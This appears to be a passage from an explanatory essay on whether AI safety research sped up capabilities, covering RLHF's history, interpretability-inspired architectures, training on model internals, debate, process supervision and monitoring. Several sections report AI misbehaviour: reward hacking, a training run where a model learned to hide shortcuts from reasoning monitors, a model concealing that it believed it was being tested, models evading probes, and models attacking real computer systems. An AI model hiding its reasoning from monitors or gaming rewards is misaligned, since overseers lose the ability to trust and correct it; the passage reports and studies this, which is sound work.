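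"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites a long line of earlier work on learning from human preferences and describes its algorithm as following the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. The earlier researchers had used small problems with hand-coded features, and the new paper made the idea work with large neural networks. Christiano later recalled that, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

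He tried the method on language models the same year, but the prototype was not promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving succeeded two years later. Its paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), describes training a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to continue stories in a chosen style. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred its continuations to the untuned model's at least 86 per cent of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model had become what the team called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Some raters seem to have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the model learned to copy because they rewarded it.

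By 2019, a group outside OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues, had also learned a reward function from human ratings of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI cite that work. They took their drift penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had applied related methods to implicit preferences in dialogue.

OpenAI's next attempt was much better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, working closely with their raters to keep the judgements consistent. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to those written by people 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing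 longer summaries, which explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over supervised training.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were partly motivated by longer-term concern about misalignment. A summariser that makes things up does little damage, but the mistakes of more powerful systems would be subtler and more dangerous. They released the comparisons and some of the code, so any company that wanted better summaries could start from their results.

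### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users asked. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and took most of the requests used in training from OpenAI's customers.

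The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised training, the main alternative to RLHF in the later argument. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so it is an efficient way to collect data. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 further requests.

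Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the version trained only on example answers the contractors wrote in about 73 per cent of comparisons.

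Training on human feedback made the models more useful largely by getting them to apply abilities they already had, so the small model's success does not show that it was cleverer than the large one. Ouyang and colleagues measured how well the models served OpenAI's customers. On several standard tests of reading and translation, their first version did worse than GPT-3. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training back in.

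The alignment tax shows why this kind of safety work is so likely to spread. Ouyang and colleagues wanted it low because companies might otherwise prefer unaligned systems. Training the largest InstructGPT model also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That result would have pleased both a safety team hoping for adoption and a product team hoping for revenue.

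InstructGPT was better at following instructions than at being safe. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions. When asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. A censor can also use a model that follows instructions in this way.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year. OpenAI made ChatGPT free to use on a public web page. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which they called the fastest growth of any consumer internet application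 they could recall.

ChatGPT combined several changes: a stronger base model than the original GPT-3, dialogue training data, RLHF, a simple interface and free access. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, later said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models that developers had been able to use for almost a year. He credited its success to being easy to access and better aligned with what people wanted from it, which leaves open how much each contributed.

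### What RLHF does in 2026

RLHF is now a smaller part of training. Lambert's (2026) lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes InstructGPT's three steps as the basis for current methods. Developers have since added more stages and more data, and much of the feedback now comes from other AI systems instead of people, as in constitutional AI.

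The largest change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answer, so developers need no reward model and no raters. They can also train for much longer, because the model can't exploit a reward model's errors in imitating human preferences. This training produced the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and developers have been putting more of their computing power into it. Lambert says human preferences are still used, but work on them is progressing more slowly and is no longer the industry's main focus.

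Pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a model most of its knowledge, and supervised training then teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training uses judgments of whole answers, which according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* makes a model richer and more flexible. Lambert thinks the early methods drew out what the base model already contained, so the base model limited how capable the result could be. He leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also teaches new abilities.

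That history supports one part of Christiano's defence, his argument that RLHF mainly made AI more useful and did little for the capabilities most relevant to catastrophe. The strongest abilities of today's models do seem to come mostly from elsewhere. RLHF may have contributed to them indirectly, since training on checkable answers applies the same kind of algorithm to language models and the early RLHF teams had to build the engineering for it. But Ziegler and colleagues list researchers who had trained language systems by reinforcement on automatic scores since 2015, so this kind of training could have developed without human feedback.

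### Would simpler training have done as well?

In 2023, Christiano thought RLHF was not yet important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could have dealt with the obvious problems. In his view, ChatGPT amazed people because it was a free assistant made for ordinary users and they had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka answered that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he thought it accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

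Habryka's description leaves out the better base model and the dialogue data. But InstructGPT's 73 per cent win rate over supervised training is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well", at least for the small supervised dataset OpenAI had at the time. Christiano relied on two later OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which had supervised training on highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He had seen only modest differences between them on similar tasks.

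The best testimony on whether ChatGPT needed reinforcement learning comes from John Schulman, who led its creation. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But he said one round of training on human-written dialogues would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own answers and retrain it on the edited versions several times. He called this process non-trivial and said it looked a bit more like reinforcement learning.

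Schulman also told Patel that OpenAI had released another RLHF-trained model shortly before ChatGPT, and that it would have come fairly close to ChatGPT if someone had given it a chat interface. It wrote well but was less accurate about its own limits. He said raters found a chat assistant easier to judge because they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Schulman's account supports Christiano's view that the dialogue format contributed much to ChatGPT's success. It gives less support to his view that RLHF was dispensable, because the earlier model had also been trained with RLHF.

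Habryka saw Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023 and known internally as Sydney, as a possible natural experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next-best alternative to RLHF had produced something economically unviable.

The inference has several weak points. Gwern's account of the training was a guess. Sydney also repeated itself heavily, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot, did not, even though neither used RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Sydney could also read the web, and users were deliberately planting pages for it to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not face. Finally, Microsoft launched Sydney anyway, and a company that thought RLHF indispensable to a product would have waited, although ChatGPT's success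 may have made Microsoft less patient.

Sydney is better evidence for another participant's narrower suggestion in the debate, that RLHF may improve typical answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones. Average scores don't show this difference, and large companies care a lot about terrible answers because newspapers report them. If the suggestion is right, Christiano could be right about the models' quality and still underestimate how much RLHF helped companies decide to release them.

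Later methods have not settled the matter either. In 2023 developers of open models made decent chatbots with supervised training alone, but prominent examples such as Alpaca and Vicuna learned from text written by OpenAI's models, so they benefited indirectly from RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, which dominated open models in 2024, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert estimates that it achieves 80 per cent or more of the final performance. It shows that the reinforcement-learning step was partly replaceable, but its inventors derived it from the RLHF objective, including its drift penalty, and it still needs comparisons between answers.

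### Would others have built it?

Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, but he thought that without them someone else would have developed it once language models were worth selling. He gave the example of Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and, Christiano thought, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3 made him redirect his team, which fits Christiano's view.

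Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example because Schulman also cared about safety. He suspected that a forceful argument about commercial effects would have kept Schulman off the project. Habryka wanted to see a laboratory outside Christiano's influence that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He could name only Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Roughly two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which gave a profit-seeking company time to try building such a system.

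The work by Böhm and Jaques and their colleagues is some evidence against his view. Outsiders had the main ingredients by 2019, though they worked on a smaller scale and were not aiming for a general-purpose assistant. Google also had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman described to Patel as good at chat but meant more for entertainment, such as taking on a persona, than for practical help. The idea of a useful assistant was close enough that a gap of one or two years seems plausible, but a gap of many years seems unlikely.

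Another critic argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because others would have built RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities that others would not have built. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a better form, and that a harm has to be weighed against benefits. RLHF gave safety researchers a basic method whose failures they could study, and more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

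This reply is sound, but it commits Christiano to the view that the early work advanced safety research by a useful amount and commercial use by very little. He believed this because there was hardly a market to accelerate between 2017 and 2020. But the team had polished the summarisation work until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying the results to OpenAI's products. That makes it hard to believe the two effects were so separate.

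Christiano also conceded that safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something else. He had expected the more advanced methods to start working on models much smaller than GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in size. He thought the most serious charge against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models at all, and that their work on RLHF was less serious.

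### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, better chips and earlier models had all affected investment, and he thought that if each were credited with an effect this large, the total would far exceed the investment there was to explain.

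He later withdrew part of this objection because the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their standard deviations. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A large effect from one popular product is therefore not absurd.

Habryka then explained how he reached the $10 billion figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, on a broad definition that included large companies' internal spending. He guessed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. That left $50–125 billion, of which ChatGPT had to account for only 8 to 20 per cent. One reader thought the totals were badly inflated and put the major companies' spending nearer $50 billion.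 But once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was content with the $10 billion, which was 2–5 per cent of the total.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AGI. Christiano calculated that 2–5 per cent more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that the release of ChatGPT would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which turns Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically, and he estimated 8 to 16 weeks with that included.

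Both ranges are for the release of ChatGPT, though people often misread them as estimates for RLHF. An estimate for RLHF requires multiplying each range by the share of ChatGPT's effect that was due to RLHF, then allowing for others building it anyway. Habryka put that share at one half, which reduces his 8–16 weeks to 4–8 weeks before any such allowance. Christiano gave no share, but if it were a tenth, his 1–4 weeks would shrink to less than three days. His wild guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two men's estimates therefore differ by a factor of about four for ChatGPT but can differ by a factor of ten or more for RLHF. Most of that difference comes from the question of whether supervised training would have sufficed.

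Christiano also expected the public to discover how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, even without ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, according to Schulman's interview with Patel, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. On that view, ChatGPT brought the discovery forward by less than four months. This is a good argument that ChatGPT's release made little difference, but it doesn't extend well to RLHF, because OpenAI tuned the first usable versions of GPT-4 with the same reinforcement-learning system it had built for InstructGPT. Without RLHF, GPT-4 might have made a weaker impression too.

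The race had partly started before ChatGPT. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* describes Altman as having built the technology "with billions from Microsoft", so some of Microsoft's commitment helped produce ChatGPT rather than resulting from it. Google's response supports Habryka's argument better, since by Hao's account ChatGPT changed the minds of Google's leaders about pooling computing power.

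Habryka worried more about the number of competitors than about the lost weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the independent laboratories and expected regulation to be harder once both had committed themselves. Another participant thought regulation might become easier, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would severely harm smaller rivals, and because a public shocked by sudden progress may demand such rules.

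### What evidence could still settle

Experiments can answer the technical part of the dispute. A developer could train copies of one base model, putting equal effort into repeated supervised training and into RLHF, and compare how they handle ordinary requests and adversarial ones. The InstructGPT paper made an early version of this comparison, but with too little supervised data to be decisive. A fuller test would show how much RLHF adds to a product, and so whether Habryka's estimate of half or a much smaller one is closer to the truth.

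Adoption since 2022 cannot show whether others would have built RLHF without Christiano's team, because companies took it up after OpenAI had published the method and ChatGPT had shown the benefit of using it. Internal records from Google or another laboratory might help if they showed that a similar project was under way before then.

No one can check when AGI would have arrived without ChatGPT, and people who agreed on how much later it would have been could still disagree about the value of the delay. Christiano shared the worry, raised by 80,000 Hours, that slower progress now could mean a more abrupt jump later. He also thought that most useful safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, so a week gained in 2018, when few people were working on the problem, was worth much less than a week gained shortly before AGI.

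## Interpretability and oversight research used to build better models

RLHF's inventors designed it to train models, so companies unsurprisingly used it to train products. Interpretability research mainly helps people understand what happens inside a network, and Guest and colleagues doubted that this understanding would speed up capabilities progress much. The best-documented test of that view begins with a paper Anthropic published in March 2022. Nine months later, researchers at Stanford and Buffalo used the paper's findings to design a rival to the transformer.

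### From induction heads to a new architecture

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, components called attention heads let each position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of head that follows a simple copying rule:

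[A][B] … [A] → [B]

An induction head makes token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". It does this with the help of another head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the previous token. The position of "sat" therefore also holds the information that "cat" came before. At the latest "cat", the induction head searches for a position holding that information, finds "sat" and copies it. The rule works even on random tokens, so the model can't be relying only on phrases memorised from its training data.

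Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. This ability lets a user teach a model a task by including a few examples in the request. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The team did this work for safety reasons, because dangerous abilities might also appear abruptly and a model that learns from its context is harder to predict.

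Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, investigated why state space models were worse at language than models that use attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows as N² for a text of N tokens. State space models instead carry a running summary of the text forward, and their computation grows as N log N. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies attention's computation by 10,000, but a state space model's by only about 167.

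"Hungry Hungry Hippos: Towards Language Modeling with State Space Models" uses two tests from the work on induction heads. In one, a marker appears in the middle of a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In the other, associative recall, the model sees a series of pairs, then the first item of one pair, and must produce the second. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. The table gives the accuracy of small two-layer models, including two earlier state space designs and the new one, called H3.

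| Design | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier designs could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the text. They built both abilities into H3. One part of its memory shifts along by one place at each step, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b] and the model keeps a record of the last few tokens. Another part can hold a token for the rest of the text. H3 compares tokens by multiplying signals together. In the example above, the first part registers that an "a" has just passed, so the model stores the 2 in long-term memory and outputs it when "a" returns.

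The design also worked on real text. Performance is usually measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0 on a collection of web pages, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier state space models. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6. The team then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest averaged 56.8 per cent on a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 55.5 and 54.6 for two transformers of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as its transformer counterpart.

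Interpretability research deserves only part of the credit for H3. State space models already generated text faster, and their compute grew more slowly with text length. Associative recall was a test from 2016. Adding a little ordinary attention also removed most of H3's three-point perplexity lead over Gated State Spaces, a design that did little better than guessing on the induction test. With two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, only 0.2 behind the H3 hybrid.

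### Whether the advance lasted

H3's successor, described in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), was also designed using tests from interpretability. It matched transformers of under a billion parameters with much less computing power in training. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treated the two papers as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author did not expect either design to become the state of the art or to bring AGI much closer, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously as a result.

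A commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that none of them, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to leading models or lasted as models grew. Simpler methods with more computing power eventually outperform almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks. The commenter granted that this record is weak reassurance, because if very few such ideas survive, we can learn little from each failure about the next idea, and a single survivor could have a very large effect.

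As of 2026, the objection is too strong. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, a joint first author of the H3 paper, published Mamba, a state space model. Its basic block adapts H3's, and they tested it on the induction task. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine layers from the Mamba family with a few attention layers, much as the H3 hybrid did. These commercial models are far larger than any that Fu and colleagues trained.

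Another case is a more direct transfer. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that trained transformers give a lot of surplus attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks and showed that keeping them in memory lets a model handle very long streams of text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a learned way for each attention head to attend to nothing, which OpenAI's documentation compares to attention sinks.

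Neither case shows that safety research sped up AI by much. Xiao's group was working on efficiency. Gu had been developing state space models before anyone described induction heads, and someone comparing those models with attention would probably have tested recall before long. Leading companies keep the architectures of their strongest models secret, so outsiders can't tell how far these ideas have spread. Guest and colleagues guessed that this route is real but small, which still looks about right.

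Another commenter was more worried that exploratory discoveries would mostly help capabilities, which are easier to improve than alignment and have more people working on them. On this view, the remedy would be narrower research, for example on how a model represents its values. But as another reader pointed out, one workable approach to alignment may be worth far more than one more way to improve capabilities. Narrow research also can't find problems that nobody has thought to look for. The dispute depends on how many good ways engineers already have to improve capabilities, and H3's small advantage over its rivals suggests that they had several.

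### Training on a model's internals

H3's designers took an idea from interpretability and then trained their model in the usual way. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability tools during training. Its co-founder Thomas McGrath set out the plan in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

Each training example yields a gradient, a set of small changes to the model's parameters that would make it do better on that example. Developers normally apply the whole gradient. Goodfire's tools split it into parts and attach a description to each. McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts teaches the maths, the pirate talk, and incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". By separating the parts, a developer could keep the maths and discard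 the rest. McGrath imagines a language model with a written constitution choosing which parts to keep for every example.

Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this by not working against what the training data pushes the model to learn, though so far they can shape only fairly simple behaviour.

McGrath expects the method to let developers control what a model learns, which would help with alignment. He also expects it to let them train on experts' written comments, which contain far more information than a score or a preference between two answers, so a model would need fewer examples. Training on comments would improve capabilities, and McGrath expects dramatically larger gains from the same computing power. He says Goodfire is not trying to build self-improving superintelligence and mainly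 wants to extract knowledge from scientific models. Other developers could still use the method for other purposes.

Critics worry more about losing a safety check than about the speed-up. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, and estimates, for example, whether the model is lying. If developers reward a model whenever the probe finds no lie, the model may become honest, or it may come to represent its lies in a form the probe misses. The probe finds no lie in either case, so developers can no longer use it to determine whether the model is honest. The critics therefore want developers to use interpretability only to audit the finished model, not to train it.

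McGrath accepts that naive versions fail in this way, but he describes an experiment on hallucinations (invented facts) that did not. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model as the copy read the answers of the version in training. The model in training could change its answers, but it could not directly change the copy's activations to hide from the probe. According to McGrath, hallucinations fell, the method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is good evidence that the method works against hallucinations, but weaker evidence that it would work against deception, where a model has more to gain by defeating the probe.

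McGrath also suggests using faster tools for training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for the final audit. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. This is a weakness because training that defeats one of them could defeat several.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended work in this area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may be much easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

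Nanda thinks some versions of the idea are safer than others. If a model can easily learn an alternative to the unwanted behaviour, it usually will, so fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the alternative. Retraining the probe every hundred steps worries him more, because each new probe closes off one way of hiding the behaviour, and the process may end with a model that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is a reliable audit yet, so critics may be protecting something that does not work. He thinks leading companies would use the technique only for a major gain, because it would be awkward to add to their training systems.

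Readers disputed the last point, and one estimated that the change would take a few days at most. Nanda himself then noticed that a standard reward model is, in effect, a probe on a network's final layer, so companies have been doing something similar for years without obvious damage to interpretability. This weakens the claims that the technique is impractical and that it is sure to ruin interpretability tools.

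The more serious disagreement was over the burden of proof. A critic predicted that companies will use any technique that seems to cure reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task) unless somebody has already shown that it hides the problem. Nanda answered that this would be easy to show and that he would probably assign a student to it. But he added that someone would also have to show that the damaged tools were useful, which was easier to argue for a model's written reasoning.

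Google later obtained evidence on written reasoning from a training mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts covered what the model wrote while reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, so anyone reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

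The result supports the critics' general fear, because the model did learn to leave less evidence for a monitor. It doesn't settle the question for activations, because escaping a probe could be much harder. A model can easily leave a sentence out of its written reasoning and still take the shortcut as before. To escape a probe, it has to change how it represents the shortcut while keeping the ability to take it, and Goodfire's frozen copy is meant to make that even harder. A direct test would repeat Google's comparison with a probe in place of the penalty on reasoning, and count the shortcuts by an independent method.

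One critic also could not see how Goodfire would earn what its investors expected except by helping leading companies train their models. Nanda thought this was a poor business plan because there were only about five possible customers, and each could rediscover the methods for perhaps $25 million or less. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The reported price is far above Nanda's figure, but OpenAI's interest seems to have come from a safety problem.

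The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Goodfire may therefore supply both tools that shape a model and tools that check it. The division McGrath proposed would then matter commercially as well as technically, because a developer that owned Goodfire would own both kinds of tool.

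### Debate and step-by-step checking

Scalable oversight means methods for judging AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. It is more closely connected to capabilities than interpretability is. A developer cannot train a model well on a task without a way to tell good work from bad, so a method that lets people judge work on harder tasks also lets developers train models on those tasks.

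*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because the honest debater can direct the judge to the exact point where the other's case fails, and the judge has to settle only that point. The paper showed that, in an idealised version with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle a far larger class of problems through debate than by checking a single expert's proof.

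The experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

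Language models later made a more realistic test of debate possible. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent and that of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried more kinds of task the same year. Debate helped AI judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but on tasks such as maths and coding it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

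These gains were in the judge's performance; debate did not make the debaters more capable, since they had the whole image or story from the start. It would do so only if developers used the judge's verdicts as a training signal, and there is little public documentation of anyone training a commercial model that way. A simpler, related method has come closer to commercial use. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in code, and said it was starting to use such models to help the people who rate answers for RLHF.

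Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, has had a clearer effect on capabilities. The alternative, outcome supervision, marks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets full marks and the model learns to repeat both. Safety researchers had another reason to prefer process supervision, which rewards reasoning that people approve of and does not encourage a model to reach a good result by any means available.

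OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper whose authors included Leike, Schulman and Sutskever. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems, and the team trained a reward model to predict whether each step was right. To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. Three steps that are 99, 95 and 40 per cent likely to be right score 0.38, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. Its choices were correct 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking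 the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax because the method they considered safer also performed better. They hoped the better performance would encourage companies to adopt the method, and they released the labels.

An earlier DeepMind study by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found a smaller advantage for process supervision. On primary-school maths problems, it led to about as many wrong final answers as marking only the outcome, which needed far less labelling. Process supervision helped more with the reasoning behind the answers. The study's best methods cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

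Companies do not always adopt useful safety methods. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it listed process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, among its unsuccessful attempts. Its engineers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was right, and the model could exploit a learned judge of steps. They rewarded correct final answers instead, and in an early version this alone raised the score on a difficult maths competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. OpenAI, which had invested most visibly in step-by-step checking, has said that it trained its first reasoning model, o1, by reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, but it did not disclose how it rewarded the steps.

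In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning for mathematical proofs, in which every step must be correct. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained one model to find flaws in proofs, used another check to confirm that the flaws were real, and rewarded a third model for proofs that passed. The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Researchers in scalable oversight had long proposed using AI critics to supervise work that people can't easily check, and DeepSeek used this approach to build a model that was better at mathematics.

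It is unclear how much safety researchers contributed to that result. A company that wanted proofs would have needed a proof-checker anyway, and teachers were marking the steps of students' solutions long before AI existed. But the labels and comparison that OpenAI published gave others a tested starting point. The same need for a judge will arise in every field where good work is hard to recognise, so oversight research will probably contribute more to capabilities as developers run out of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

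### Monitors and audits

The benefits of this research have also become easier to see since the argument over H3. When Nanda wrote his defence, he thought the only important use anyone had shown for model internals was detecting misuse with probes. These probes are valuable largely because they are cheap. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* describes probes from Google DeepMind that were at least as accurate as asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8 per cent of requests that most needed a second look produced fewer errors than using it for everything. These costs are low enough that companies have little excuse for leaving any traffic unmonitored.

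Later tools let auditors look for problems they had not specified in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The rebuilding fails if a description leaves out too much, so training pushes the descriptions to be informative. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which an auditor relying on its written reasoning would have missed. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so Anthropic confirmed the findings by other means.

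Such tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar loss of visibility in GPT-6 Astra. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie Anthropic's production monitors, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems.

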